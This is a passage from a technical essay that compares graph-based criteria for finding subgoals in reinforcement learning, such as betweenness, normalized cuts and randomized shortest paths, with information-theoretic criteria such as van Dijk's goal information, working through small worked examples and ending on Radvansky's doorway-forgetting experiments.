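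Raj and Wiggins consider a random walker on the graph. Let $Z$ be the region in which it started and $Y$ its position at time $t$. At first $Y$ determines $Z$, but the distribution of $Y$ gradually spreads over the graph and $I(Y;Z)$ falls to zero. A division into regions is good if this takes a long time. This is the information bottleneck method applied to a graph. The regions are a compressed description of the starting state, and they should keep as much as possible of its information about the later position.

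To get from here to a cut, they make two approximations. The first holds when the walker is already well mixed, so that knowing its starting region changes the probability of each position only a little. If $h$ is 1 for states in one region and −1 for states in the other, then

$$I(Y;Z) \approx \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\langle h\,h' \rangle_{2t} - \langle h \rangle^2}{1 - \langle h \rangle^2} \quad \text{nats},$$

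where $\langle h \rangle$ is the average of $h$ over starting states and $\langle h\,h' \rangle_{2t}$ is the average product of its values at two moments $2t$ apart. The second approximation holds for short times, when $\langle h\,h' \rangle_{2t}$ falls in a straight line at a rate proportional to $h^\top L h$. This is four times the number of severed edges, because $h$ changes by 2 across each of them.

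Suppose the walker starts in each state with a probability proportional to its number of neighbours, and makes one move per unit of time on average. The two approximations together then give

$$I(Y;Z) \approx \frac{1}{2} - t \cdot \mathrm{NCut}.$$

The normalized cut is therefore approximately the rate at which the walker's position loses information about where the walker started. If all starting states are equally likely, this rate is approximately the average cut instead.

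The approximations have to hold at the same time, which they do only on what Raj and Wiggins call fast-mixing graphs, where the walker becomes well mixed while the short-time formula is still accurate. The seven-state graph does not meet this condition. Its best normalized cut is 0.25, so the straight line reaches zero after two moves, but the well-mixed formula without the straight line still gives 0.27 nats at that point. This problem will be common in worlds with subgoals, because narrow doorways slow mixing.

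The two criteria can lead to the same division even when the rate is wrong. After a long time, the information left in the walker's position depends on the eigenvector that fades most slowly. Spectral methods use the same eigenvector to approximate the normalized cut. On the seven-state graph, the two divisions that separate the triangles, with D in either group, then keep the most information, 1.9 times as much as separating a1 and a2 from the rest. They also have the lowest normalized cut.

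Raj and Wiggins compared the best divisions under each criterion on random 32-node graphs made from two groups, with 500 graphs for each of four levels of mixing between the groups. When the groups were distinct, the two criteria chose the same division with high probability. However, both searches started from the true groups and improved the division by moving one node at a time. This favours agreement, because both could stop near that starting point. Raj and Wiggins tested the accuracy of the approximations on graphs of 16 to 64 nodes. They also require every node to belong to exactly one region and give no rule for choosing the number of regions.

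The main limitation for subgoals is that the walker has no goal. The result links cuts to information about position, while van Dijk's measures are about goals. The result does apply to some existing methods for finding bottleneck states. Machado and colleagues describe work by Stachenfeld and colleagues, who used eigenvectors of the successor representation to approximate a normalized cut into several regions.

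Van Dijk's room-shaped groups of goals are the closest match in his work to Raj and Wiggins's groups of states, and both come from the information bottleneck. Raj and Wiggins group starting states from which a random walker ends up in similar places, whereas van Dijk groups goals that call for similar moves. Both methods tend to group by room because a random walker takes a long time to find the door out, and an agent outside a room heads for the same door to reach any goal inside.

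We can check this on the seven-state graph, using two labels for the goals and weighting each state by how often the agent moves from it. The labels give the most information about the agent's moves when each triangle has its own label and D has either one. They then carry 0.69 of the 1.12 bits of goal information per move, compared with 0.53 when a1 and a2 share one label and all other goals share the other. So here the goal groups and the normalized cut agree, including on the tie over D.

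This is good evidence that the two kinds of criterion agree about regions. It doesn't prove that goal groups minimise a cut, and it gives no reason to expect the criteria to rank individual states the same way. A division also marks no states until it is turned into subgoals, and there are several ways to do that with D on either side of the boundary.

### Betweenness for travellers who save information

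The third result starts with betweenness and adds a price on information. Kivimäki, Lebichot and colleagues (2015), in *Two betweenness centrality measures based on Randomized Shortest Paths*, imagine a traveller who wants a cheap route from $s$ to $t$ but can depart only so far from a random walk. Among all probability distributions over paths $\wp$ with a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence from the random walk, they look for the one with the lowest expected cost. We can also write this as a trade-off:

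$$\min_P \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P[c(\wp)] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P \,\big\|\, P^{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr) \right\}, \qquad P(\wp) = \frac{1}{Z_{st}}\, P^{\mathrm{ref}}(\wp)\, e^{-\beta c(\wp)}.$$

Here $P^{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the probability of each path under the random walk, $c$ is the cost of a path, and $Z_{st}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In physics, $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. When $\beta$ is high, the traveller keeps to the lowest-cost paths, and when $\beta$ is low, the traveller's movement is close to the random walk.

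Kivimäki and colleagues score each state in two ways. The simple measure is the expected number of visits, added up over all starts and goals. The net measure cancels moves back and forth along the same edge, and so counts only progress through the state. Their limits are:

| | High $\beta$ (low temperature) | $\beta$ near 0 (high temperature) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple measure | Shortest-path betweenness | Proportional to the number of neighbours |
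| Net measure | Shortest-path betweenness | Current-flow betweenness |

In the entries for high $\beta$, tied shortest paths count in proportion to their probability under the random walk, not equally as in ordinary betweenness. Kivimäki and colleagues write that the difference is very small in practice. The entry for the number of neighbours holds only for a connected graph with two-way edges. Current-flow betweenness treats the graph as an electrical circuit and measures how much current passes through each state when one state is the source and another the drain. *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* supports such a measure on the grounds that a state on a slightly longer route between two groups gets no credit from the groups' shortest paths, however useful that route is.

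On the seven-state graph with a cost of 1 per move, the simple measure ranks D first when $\beta$ is above about 0.53. Below that value, a3 and b3 rank above D, because each has three neighbours and a wandering traveller visits them more often. The net measure ranks D first at every value of $\beta$, because every trip between the triangles makes exactly one net crossing of D, and wandering in and out of D cancels out.

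The formula for these paths closely resembles van Dijk's formula for a policy that limits goal information, which multiplies the agent's habit $p(a \mid s)$ by $e^{\beta U(s,a,g)}$. Both come from limiting how far behaviour may depart from a default. Kivimäki and colleagues fix their default in advance, but van Dijk's habit changes with the policy. No other default gives a lower average divergence than the habit. For an agent that always takes shortest paths on the seven-state graph, the divergence from a random walk is 2.80 bits per trip, the same as Rosvall and colleagues' sum, and the divergence from its own habit is 2.46 bits, the same as the one-step goal information.

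The two formulas also differ in whether they count information needed later in the trip. Randomized shortest paths include it, so the traveller may avoid a junction with many exits. Van Dijk's goal-information policy limits the information used at each step, but its $U$ contains only rewards. In an earlier chapter on agents with a single task, he reduces the value of an action by the information the agent expects to need later. A version of that method with several goals would be closer to randomized shortest paths.

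*Efficient network navigation with partial information* (Yan, Sporns and Avena-Koenigsberger, 2020) brings the two traditions closer by combining the costs of moving and of information in a Markov decision process. It shows that a traveller can navigate a whole network efficiently with only partial information.

In randomized shortest paths, information affects which paths the traveller takes, but the score counts every visit to a state equally, whether the traveller makes a difficult choice there or has only one way to go. In the terms of the first derivation, the method generalises traffic and leaves out branching. At high $\beta$, with unique shortest paths, the simple measure ranks states exactly as betweenness does, so the two agree in the strict sense. However, the simple measure counts the visits of a traveller who is penalised for using information, and goal information can still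 rank the same states differently.

How much information a traveller can use to choose a route can also change which kind of place stands out. Kivimäki and colleagues mapped both measures on the streets of Lower and Midtown Manhattan. At high $\beta$, when the traveller can use more information, the busiest route was Broadway, a diagonal that shortens many trips across the grid. At lower values, when the traveller wanders more, it was FDR Drive, along the eastern shore, where there are few other streets to take. Broadway resembles the extra link in Şimşek and Barto's Shortcut domain, and FDR Drive is more like a doorway, a bottleneck that even a wanderer has to pass through. Kivimäki and colleagues didn't test either road as a subgoal, but their maps suggest that a bottleneck state would remain a reasonable subgoal for an agent that navigates badly, whereas a shortcut would be useful mainly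 to an agent that can find it.

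## Cases where the graph stays the same and the subgoals differ

The results that link betweenness, cuts and goal information depend on conditions such as equally likely goals and moves that always work. We can test how much these conditions matter by keeping the state graph fixed and changing one other thing at a time. Unweighted cuts and Laplacian eigenvectors depend only on the graph, so they stay the same in every case below. Weighted betweenness and the information measures can change, but not in the same cases.

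### The same traffic through a corridor and a junction

Suppose every trip on the seven-state graph starts at a1 or a2 and ends at b1 or b2, and the four combinations are equally likely. All four trips pass through a3, D and b3. If each trip has weight 1, weighted betweenness is 4 at these three states and 0 elsewhere. All three are subgoals under the local-maximum rule, since none of them has a neighbour with a higher score.

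Goal information distinguishes b3 from a3 and D. From a3 the agent always continues to D, and from D it always continues to b3, so it needs 0 bits of goal information at both states. At b3 it goes to b1 on half of the trips and to b2 on the other half, so it needs 1 bit. All of this information is new, because none of the agent's earlier actions depended on its goal. IR-VIC gives the same answer if its two options end at b1 and b2.

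If we reverse the trips, so that they start on the right and end on the left, the bit of goal information moves from b3 to a3. Weighted betweenness doesn't change, because a reversed path passes through the same states. If instead 90 per cent of the original trips end at b1, the goal information at b3 falls to 0.47 bits. If all of them end there, it falls to zero, and no state qualifies as a subgoal under the information criterion. In both cases the betweenness scores stay at 4, as long as the weights still add up to 4.

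The planning view gives a third answer. With iterative deepening, D is again the best place to divide the search, even though the agent has nothing to decide there. Dividing at D takes 15.5 states per trip, compared with 18 for b3 and 20 for a3. The state that saves a planner the most work can therefore differ from the state where an agent has to consult its goal.

Goyal and colleagues use a similar case to argue that decision states make better subgoals than bottleneck states. In their example, an agent starts at the bottom of the stem of a T-shaped maze, and the goal is at one end or the other of the top bar. They point out that every state in this maze is a bottleneck state, which makes the label useless, but only the junction is a decision state.

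This is right if "bottleneck" means any state whose removal separates the maze, or any state that many successful trips cross. It is less convincing against methods that rank states. Suppose the stem has $k$ cells below the junction and each arm has $m$ cells. If all pairs of states are weighted equally, the junction lies between $2km + m^2$ pairs, while a stem cell with $i$ cells below it lies between $i(k + 2m - i)$ pairs. The junction therefore has the highest betweenness unless the stem is more than four times as long as an arm. The normalized cut also helps identify the junction. When the stem and the arms have three cells each, three cuts tie for the lowest value, and the junction is an endpoint of all three.

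However, these methods find the junction because of the shape of the maze, so they would still find it if the goal were always in the left arm and the agent had nothing to decide. If we weight betweenness by the trips the agent makes, the junction ties with every cell of the stem above the start, so adding the task to betweenness makes it worse at telling the junction from the corridor.

A graph measure can avoid this problem if it also includes branching, the entropy of the split among a state's exits. For the four trips on the seven-state graph, this entropy is 1 bit at b3 and 0 at D.

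### Renaming the actions

As van Dijk pointed out for his two kinds of goal group, renaming the actions differently in each state leaves goal information unchanged but can alter how much an agent needs to know about its position, $I(S;A \mid G)$. In the earlier example of the four trips, suppose the agent's actions are called "forward" and "turn". At every state up to D, "forward" leads one step closer to b3. At b3, "forward" leads to b1 and "turn" leads to b2. An agent going to b1 always chooses "forward", so it needs no information about its position. An agent going to b2 chooses "turn" once in four moves, which takes 0.81 bits per move, so the average over the two goals is 0.41 bits. If the two names are swapped at D alone, the average more than doubles to 0.91 bits per move, while the goal information stays at 0.25 bits per move.

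In *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, Polani (2011) measured how action names affect the information an agent needs in an 11 × 11 grid with one goal in the north-east corner. When the names were consistent, an agent on a shortest path needed only 0.166 bits per step about its position. In most cells north and east are equally good, so the agent can choose between them at random. Only the 20 cells along the north and east walls require a particular direction. Each of these takes 1 bit, which averages to about a sixth of a bit over the 120 cells outside the goal. After Polani shuffled the names at random in every cell, the agent needed more than 1.1 bits per step. Its best routes were exactly as long as before, about 10.1 steps on average, and its movements would have looked the same to an observer.

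Shuffling the action names doesn't always make a task harder. *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* repeats the experiment on a small grid with four kinds of goal. With consistent names, the agent needs no information when the goal is the whole northern edge, 0.80 bits when it is a line through the middle and 1.28 bits when it is the central cell. Randomly renaming the actions raises the average information needed for the northern edge, the middle line and a corner goal, but lowers it for the central cell. This is probably because, with consistent names, each of the four actions is right in equally many cells around a central goal. Renaming makes these numbers unequal, so the agent can rely on the names that work in more cells.

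The most favourable renaming, which the paper calls a perfect twist, lets the agent reach the goal from anywhere by repeating one action. Similarly, a hiker who follows signposts to a hut can ignore compass directions, although the signs do not change the trail's route.

Weighting the edges cannot reproduce these differences, because the renamed worlds have the same edges, costs and probabilities. A graph could represent the differences only if each edge were also labelled with the name of its action.

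### When the cheapest route leaves the shortest path

Because consistent names let an agent use the same actions in many places, they can make a detour worthwhile. *A space of goals* studies such detours by charging an agent for the information it uses as well as for its steps. The cost of getting from state $s$ to goal $g$ is

$$F_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta} \log_2 \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\hat p(a_t)}\right)\right],$$

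where each step costs 1 and a low $\beta$ makes information expensive. The habit $\hat p(a)$ is how often the agent takes each action on its way to $g$, averaged over all the places it passes through. Van Dijk's habit instead averages over goals within one state. So the price here is on information about position, which depends on the action names.

Counting the information an agent needs distorts distances. On a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, the centre and a corner are four steps apart in both directions. An agent that takes nearly the shortest routes uses 1.42 bits in total to go from the centre to the corner, but 5.42 bits to go back. The return takes more information because the agent may need any of its four moves to reach the centre, depending on where it is, but only two to reach the corner from anywhere. When the paper draws the grid to reflect these distances, giving information more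 weight pulls the corners towards each other, until the flat grid looks like a net wrapped around a ball.

Subgoals enter through a test that also underlies betweenness. If only steps count, a state $s'$ lies on a shortest path from $s$ to $g$ exactly when the distance from $s$ to $s'$ plus the distance from $s'$ to $g$ equals the whole distance. The paper applies the same test to $F$:

$$F_g(s) = F_{s'}(s) + F_g(s').$$

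A sequence of states that passes is called an "infodesic", after the geodesics in ordinary geometry. The agent can visit a state in the middle of one on the way without incurring an extra penalty. Exact equality is rare when information is heavily penalized, so the paper also includes sequences that come close.

On a 7 × 7 grid with diagonal moves and $\beta = 0.07$, the corners appeared most often in the middle of such sequences, although they have zero betweenness. In one example, the goal is a cell next to the centre and the agent starts three steps away, near the opposite edge. Going through a corner takes at least seven steps, but its total cost was about 19 per cent lower than going directly. The agent can reach the corner with little attention to its position, because the walls stop it from overshooting, and from there the goal lies straight along the diagonal.

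The largest reduction in total cost comes with $\beta = 0.01$, when information is penalized so heavily that the agent can hardly distinguish one cell from another. The agent starts in a corner, and its goal is the next cell. A single policy for the whole grid mostly uses two moves, and both run into a wall in the starting corner. The agent escapes with a probability of only about 0.016 per step, and the total cost is 73.9. If it first aims for the cell diagonally inside the corner and then switches to the policy for its goal, the total cost is 10.92.

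As the paper acknowledges, the calculation of that saving leaves out the information an agent needs to keep track of which of its two policies it is using. At $\beta = 0.01$, one bit counts as much as 100 steps, while the whole saving is worth 63. If keeping track took even one bit, the subgoal would make the trip worse overall. The paper shows that the problem disappears when the two policies never apply in the same state, and proposes adding a penalty for switching.

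The corners serve as subgoals partly because bumping into a wall wastes only one step. According to the paper, a heavier penalty should make walls and corners more distant instead of closer. The graph of possible moves would be the same under either penalty.

A weighted graph can't reproduce $F$ exactly. Shortest-path distances always obey the triangle inequality, so a trip through a third place can't be shorter than the direct distance. The values 73.9 and 10.92 violate this, so no edge lengths could produce them. A suitable switching cost might remove this obstacle, but the length of a move would still depend on the agent's final goal, because the habit does, and an ordinary edge has the same length whatever the goal is.

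People may face a similar trade-off. In *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023) trained participants to follow one route through a virtual maze, then asked them to reach known places either however they liked or by new shortcuts. Their analysis weighs a plan's quality, such as its length, against the effort of finding and carrying it out. On this account, two people in the same maze could have good reason to choose different routes if they had first learned different ones.

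### When the agent can't see everything

As Polani points out, the minimum $I(S;A)$ for a task is the least information about its position that an agent without memory must observe to behave optimally. An agent that observes less has to take longer routes, and how much longer depends on the goal, even in the same grid. A blind agent that chooses randomly between north and east reaches the corner in 14.5 steps on average, compared with 10.1 for an agent that can see, because the walls guide it there. With the goal in the centre, where no wall helps, a blind agent takes about 205 steps and a sighted one 5.5. If the action names are shuffled, the blind agent needs more than 222 steps to reach even the corner, because it no longer has a pair of actions that keep moving it in the right direction.

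Poor visibility can create subgoals. *A space of goals* gives an example from mountaineering. A walker in fog who heads straight for a hut beside a fence may reach the fence without knowing whether the hut is to the left or the right. So the walker aims for a point well to the east of the hut, then follows the fence west. In clear weather the paths are the same, but the walker doesn't need to aim for that point. A related study, *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011), examines how an agent's choices can reduce the amount of sensory information it will have to process later.

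An agent may also not know which state is its goal. Suppose it starts at a1 in the seven-state example and has to reach either b1 or b2, but only a sign at a2 indicates which. The trip ends as soon as the agent enters one of the two. If it goes straight to one of them, it takes four steps and is right half the time. If it goes by way of a2, it takes five steps and is always right. When success matters much more than one extra step, a2 is an essential subgoal.

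Betweenness gives a2 a score of 0, since no shortest path between two other states crosses it. Goal information is also 0 there, because the agent moves from a2 to a3 whatever the sign shows. The 1 bit appears at b3, where the agent uses what it has learned. Van Dijk's model leaves out what it takes to acquire a goal, because it assumes the agent already has the whole goal in long-term memory.

A graph whose vertices each represent a position together with what the agent knows would solve the problem. "At a3, goal unknown" and "at a3, goal is b1" would then be separate vertices. Every route from not knowing the goal to knowing it would lead through a2, and weighted betweenness could find a2. But the graph would be larger, with up to 21 vertices here instead of seven, and whoever builds it would have to know in advance which facts matter.

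Experiments have not yet isolated the effect of observation. The InfoBot agent that followed walls could see 3 × 3 cells, and the one that went from doorway to doorway could see 7 × 7. Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider view, which showed the agent a whole room at once and so gave it no reason to go near the walls. That is plausible, but the two agents also had different mazes and tasks.

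### A shortcut that sometimes fails

An unweighted graph leaves out transition probabilities. For example, we can add an action to the seven-state example that takes the agent from a1 straight to b1 with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it at a1. The graph gains the same edge from a1 to b1 whether $p$ is 0.5 or 0.2.

Let every trip start at a1 and end at b1 or b2 with equal probability, and suppose the agent knows its goal. Walking takes four steps to either one. Jumping until it works takes $1/p$ steps on average to reach b1, and one more to reach b2. The best policy, and the place where the agent needs its goal, depend on $p$:

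| Probability that a jump works | Best route to b1 | Best route to b2 | Where the choice of move depends on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Jump (2 steps on average) | Jump (3 steps) | Nowhere |
| 0.3 | Jump (3.3 steps) | Walk (4 steps) | a1, 1 bit |
| 0.2 | Walk (4 steps) | Walk (4 steps) | b3, 1 bit |

(As before, stopping doesn't count as a move. If it did, an agent whose jumps work half the time would need 1 bit when it lands on b1, to know whether it has arrived.)

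The sticking door in the previous section changed only how often the agent had to act at D. Here the noise changes the route, and the decision moves to the other side of the graph. Betweenness with equal edge lengths gives the same result in all three rows. The shortest path to b2 crosses b1, so b1 is the only state with a score above zero, even when jumping is a bad choice.

Giving unreliable moves longer edges largely fixes this, just as edge weights made it possible to find the gaps with betweenness in the grid with two kinds of terrain. If the jump has length $1/p$, the shortest paths match the best policy in every row. Weighted betweenness still gives a1 a score of zero when $p$ is 0.3, because the trips begin there. A graph measure would again have to include how traffic divides among the exits to identify the decision at a1.

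Probabilities help cut-based methods less. Q-Cut uses them as capacities, so a less reliable jump adds less to the capacity of a cut. But any cut that separates a1 from b1 must include the jump, however unreliable it is, and the minimum cuts go through the same edges for every value of $p$.

Edge lengths work here because a failed jump only wastes time. If a failed jump instead landed the agent on b2, it would add a step to a trip to b1 but none to a trip to b3, since b3 is next to both b1 and b2. No single set of lengths would then give the right expected number of steps for every goal, although a calculation with the full transition probabilities would. *A space of goals* suggests that limits on information can also favour longer but simpler and safer routes. It doesn't test this with unreliable moves, because every move in its simulations works as intended.

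The table below lists the cases. "Weighted betweenness" means the betweenness score with equal edge lengths and each trip weighted by how often it occurs.

| What changes while the possible moves stay the same | Weighted betweenness | Information measures | Can a weighted graph measure reproduce the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips run only from a1 or a2 to b1 or b2 | 4 at a3, D and b3 | Goal information is 1 bit at b3 and 0 at a3 and D | Yes, if it records how traffic divides among exits |
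| The same trips run in reverse | No change | The bit moves to a3 | Yes, if it also records direction |
| The names of two actions are swapped at D | No change | Goal information stays the same; position information rises from 0.41 to 0.91 bits per move | No, unless edges carry action names |
| Information about position becomes expensive in an open grid | No change; corners stay at 0 when diagonal moves are possible | Cheap routes often pass through corners | Not exactly, because the costs violate the triangle inequality |
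| Only a sign at a2 shows which goal is the right one | No change; a2 stays at 0 | Goal information stays at b3 and misses a2 | Yes, on a larger graph that includes what the agent knows |
| A jump from a1 to b1 becomes less reliable | No change; only b1 scores above 0 | The decision appears at a1, then moves to b3 | The routes, yes, if failures only cause delay; the decision at a1 also requires the division among exits |

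## Whether information explains more than the graph does

Reversing the trips or renaming an action on a fixed graph changes the information scores but not weighted betweenness. This difference does not by itself show that goal information explains anything about subgoals that the graph does not. Deciding whether it does requires a test that favours neither side.

The philosopher James Woodward gives an interventionist account in *Making Things Happen* (2003), in which an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if we had changed one factor and held the others fixed. The height of a flagpole helps to explain the length of its shadow, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow. The shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height, because the shadow grows every evening while the pole stays the same height.

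One account of subgoals adds explanatory content to another if it predicts how subgoals would respond to a change that the other account has no variable for. The prediction may be wrong, so meeting this test doesn't show that the account is true. We must also identify subgoals by something we can observe independently of the account's own score, such as the places people choose as subgoals or the options that speed up learning. If we define subgoals as states with high new goal information, they will change with goal information by definition, whatever the world is like.

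### The case that information is redundant

Suppose we have a complete description of a family of tasks, with the transition probabilities, the rewards for each goal, the goal distribution and the distribution of starting states. We add the required level of performance $C$ and a rule for choosing among equally good policies. The policy then follows by calculation, and the information scores follow from the policy:

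$$\bigl(p(s' \mid s,a),\; R_g,\; p(g),\; p(s_0),\; C\bigr) \;\longrightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s,g) \;\longrightarrow\; I_{\text{new}}(s).$$

Two worlds that match on everything at the left have the same information scores at every state, so measuring information can't reveal any fact about the environment that the description left out.

When shortest paths are unique, we can see where the scores will be high without using information theory, by drawing the tree of shortest paths from each starting state and marking the forks. In the seven-state example, the tree from a1 forks at a1, where one path leads to a2 and five lead to a3. It then runs straight through a3 and D and forks again at b3. On trips from a1, the new goal information is 0.65 bits at a1, 0 at a3 and D, and 1 bit at b3. Each figure is the entropy of how the goals still ahead are split among the branches.

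Van Dijk accepts an important part of this argument. He writes that when an agent organises itself under cognitive limits, the organisation can come only from the environment, the agent's goals and its embodiment (its body and the actions available to it). If so, information summarises these three sources and is not a separate one.

The argument is valid, but it applies to every criterion for subgoals. Betweenness depends only on the list of edges and adds no facts to it. Planning cost depends only on the graph, the tasks and the search algorithm. If a measure explained nothing whenever we could calculate it from a fuller description, none of these measures would explain anything. The important questions are which calculation picks out the subgoals and which facts it needs as inputs.

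### Limits that belong to the agent

Van Dijk sees a benefit in defining subgoals by what the agent has to process instead of by external properties of the world, because this lets him tell doorway subgoals from crossing subgoals. Modhe and colleagues similarly argue for IR-VIC that information-based subgoals depend on what the agent knows and can act on, while bottleneck states depend on how the environment is connected. They add that bottleneck states are hard to use when the agent sees only part of its surroundings or doesn't know the transition probabilities.

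A defender of the graph can answer that weighted betweenness already captures much of this through its path weights and edge lengths, so both accounts can represent a change in the goal distribution. If the graph measure also includes how traffic divides among a state's exits, it equals one-step goal information when shortest paths are unique. But it then contains the entropy of the agent's choices, which makes it an information measure, and the remaining dispute is mostly about which tradition gets the credit.

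Path weights and edge lengths can't represent a change in the agent that doesn't affect its trips. Suppose two agents make the same 42 trips on the seven-state graph, one with a perfect memory of its trip so far and the other with no memory. Leaving D takes 1 bit of goal information for the agent without memory and an average of 0.25 bits for the agent with memory. If we rank states by information per move, D comes second for the agent without memory, after a3 and b3, but last for the agent with memory. If we weight states by visits, D is second for both agents, but its score is 0.57 bits per trip without memory and 0.14 with it. Weighted betweenness is the same for both agents because they take identical routes.

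Memory can also affect which route an agent takes. In one of van Dijk's experiments, two equally long routes lead to a single goal, and each requires the agent's two actions equally often. The correct action changes at every step on the upper route and at every second step on the lower route. An agent without memory takes each route half the time. Van Dijk then gave the agent a memory with two possible values and had it minimise the information it would need from its senses over the whole trip. It took the upper route 78 per cent of the time, since a memory of that size is enough to keep track of the alternating actions. The average information it needed fell from 0.875 to 0.7 bits per step. The possible moves, the goal and the penalties for moving were the same with and without memory.

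By Woodward's test, this is extra content, but it concerns routes, and van Dijk didn't look for subgoals in this world. Someone who thinks information is redundant can also add the agent's memory to the inputs and again calculate the scores from them. But the inputs then describe the agent as well as the environment, as van Dijk and Modhe and colleagues say they must. So information is redundant given a full description of the agent and its world, but not given only the state graph, even with weights for the trips.

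The reply works only if the limits are facts about the agent. In IR-VIC, the agent's limit is the penalty $\beta$ on information about its option. Modhe and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.000001, as well as no penalty. At 0.1, the agent failed to learn options that led reliably to different places. They used 0.01 because results were best there and declined at smaller values. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but a limit chosen for its results can't explain why an agent has the subgoals it has. For a person or an animal, we would have to measure the limit separately, perhaps with a memory test, and then predict the subgoals from it.

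### Solving the tasks before finding the subgoals

Subgoals are supposed to help an agent find good policies, but van Dijk needs a good policy for every goal before he can calculate goal information. In his grid of rooms, that means several hundred policies. He can't use a beginner's policy instead, because an agent that hasn't yet learned to respond to its goal does the same thing whatever the goal is, so its goal information is zero everywhere. The scores therefore become useful only after the agent has learned much of what the subgoals were meant to help it learn.

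Betweenness has almost the same problem, since an agent that has found the shortest paths between all pairs of states no longer needs a subgoal to find its way. Cuts and eigenvectors avoid this problem because computing them requires the graph but not the shortest paths through it.

Both the graph and information approaches have ways to reduce the problem. Şimşek and Barto calculated betweenness on small graphs of recent experience. Goyal et al. and Modhe et al. trained their agents in two-room mazes and used the resulting scores to guide exploration in larger ones, so the agent solves easy tasks first and gets help with hard ones. This removes the circularity, provided that whatever makes a state important in the small maze also does so in the large one.

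Van Dijk himself answers that he isn't proposing a learning aid. He argues that the pressure to save information would favour a hierarchy of behaviour even in an agent with nothing left to learn. He stresses that the subgoals, preferred paths and memories in his experiments didn't improve his agents' performance. A commuter who knows every route across a city can still spare herself effort by thinking only as far as the next interchange, and it isn't circular for her to work out where the interchanges are from routes she already knows.

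This answer works, but it is a large concession, because researchers wanted subgoals mainly to speed up learning and planning. If goal information becomes available only to an agent that already knows what to do, it may explain how a skilled agent organises its behaviour without explaining how a beginner discovers subgoals.

Van Dijk also argues that designers who choose a hierarchy because it should speed up future learning can't, in general, know which structure will suit tasks the agent hasn't met. This criticism of rival approaches is fair, but his own scores also depend on a distribution of goals that someone has to supply.

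### Where the goals come from

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, develop this last point in criticizing InfoBot, not van Dijk's work. They describe InfoBot as a method that looks for states where the best action differs between tasks, a description that would also fit van Dijk's work. They object that the result depends heavily on the given set of tasks, that the method can't handle a single task, and that it might mark almost every state if the tasks have few best actions in common.

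The second complaint is correct by definition, because an action can't carry information about the goal if only one goal is possible. The third applies to a method that marks every state where the best action depends on the goal. On the seven-state graph with all goals equally likely, such a method would mark all seven states, since even an outer state has 0.65 bits of one-step goal information. A method that ranks states, or keeps only local peaks, avoids this.

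As an alternative, Karino and colleagues score a state by how much the agent's choice of action there affects its future reward:

$$SI(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a}\bigl[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, and the variance treats all actions as equally likely. They call the highest-scoring tenth of states critical. When the agent reaches a critical state, it takes the best action it knows 95 per cent of the time and explores less.

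They tested this on a grid of 121 cells with a column of cliffs down the middle, broken by a single gap. Stepping off a cliff ended the attempt with a penalty. The gap received the highest score. Across 100 runs, agents that took fewer risks in critical states needed a median of 6,450 steps to learn the shortest path, compared with 22,815 for agents that explored normally.

The gap looks like a doorway, but it scores highly because a wrong move there is disastrous. In an ordinary doorway the agent can step back, and Karino and colleagues criticise bottleneck methods for marking such harmless places. Unlike goal information, which measures how much the agent's choice depends on its goal, their score measures how much the choice matters. Their critical states are also not subgoals in the usual sense, because the agent never sets out to reach them and only takes more care when it is in one.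 The score depends on one task and its rewards, so it doesn't require a set of tasks.

Modhe and colleagues tried to remove the hand-chosen goals by letting the agent learn its own options, but someone must still choose how the agent learns them. They also tested an exploration bonus from DIAYN, a 2018 method that learns options an observer can tell apart at every state along the way, not just at the end. In the six-room maze, agents with the DIAYN bonus reached the goal in 0.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 92.9 per cent for IR-VIC. The two methods differ in more than one respect, but the gap suggests that the usefulness of an information score depends on the goals or options used to compute it.

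Graph methods make a similar choice less visibly. Betweenness with equal weights treats every pair of states as an equally important trip, which is an assumption about goals. It also makes the result depend on how finely someone has divided the map. Suppose a more careful surveyor splits b1 into three cells, each adjacent to the other two, to b2 and to b3. Nothing in the building has changed. The scores on the two maps are:

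| Map | a3 | D | b3 | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 is one cell | 8 | 9 | 8 | D |
| b1 is three cells, all pairs weighted equally | 12 | 15 | 16 | b3 |
| b1 is three cells, each with a third of b1's original weight | 8 | 9 | 8 | D |

The subgoal moves from D to b3 because the finer map contains more destinations beyond b3. To move it back, we have to decide how much weight the goal distribution should give the place b1 as a whole.

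Cuts also depend on the map. Cutting the graph on either side of D gives the same normalized cut on the original map, but on the finer map the cut between D and b3 is better, at 0.16 compared with 0.19. Eigenvectors of the successor representation also involve a choice, since they depend on the agent's policy.

Van Dijk treated every cell of his grid as an equally likely goal, which is the same default assumption that users of betweenness make. His scores would also change if someone redrew the map. The objection that someone has to choose the goals therefore counts about equally against goal information and betweenness. It counts less against unweighted cuts, but only because they ignore which trips the agent will make.

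### Forgetting at doorways

The information account also predicts that an agent keeping only the goal information it still needs will discard some of it at a doorway, where knowing which door to take stops being useful. At the end of his chapter on goals, van Dijk suggests in one sentence that this could be related to experiments in which people forget things as they walk through a door.

In the first of these experiments, described in *Walking Through Doorways Causes Forgetting*, Radvansky and Copeland (2006) had people move through a virtual building and asked them about objects they were carrying or had just put down. People found the information harder to retrieve after moving to a new room than after moving within the same room, and the effect was larger for the object they were carrying.

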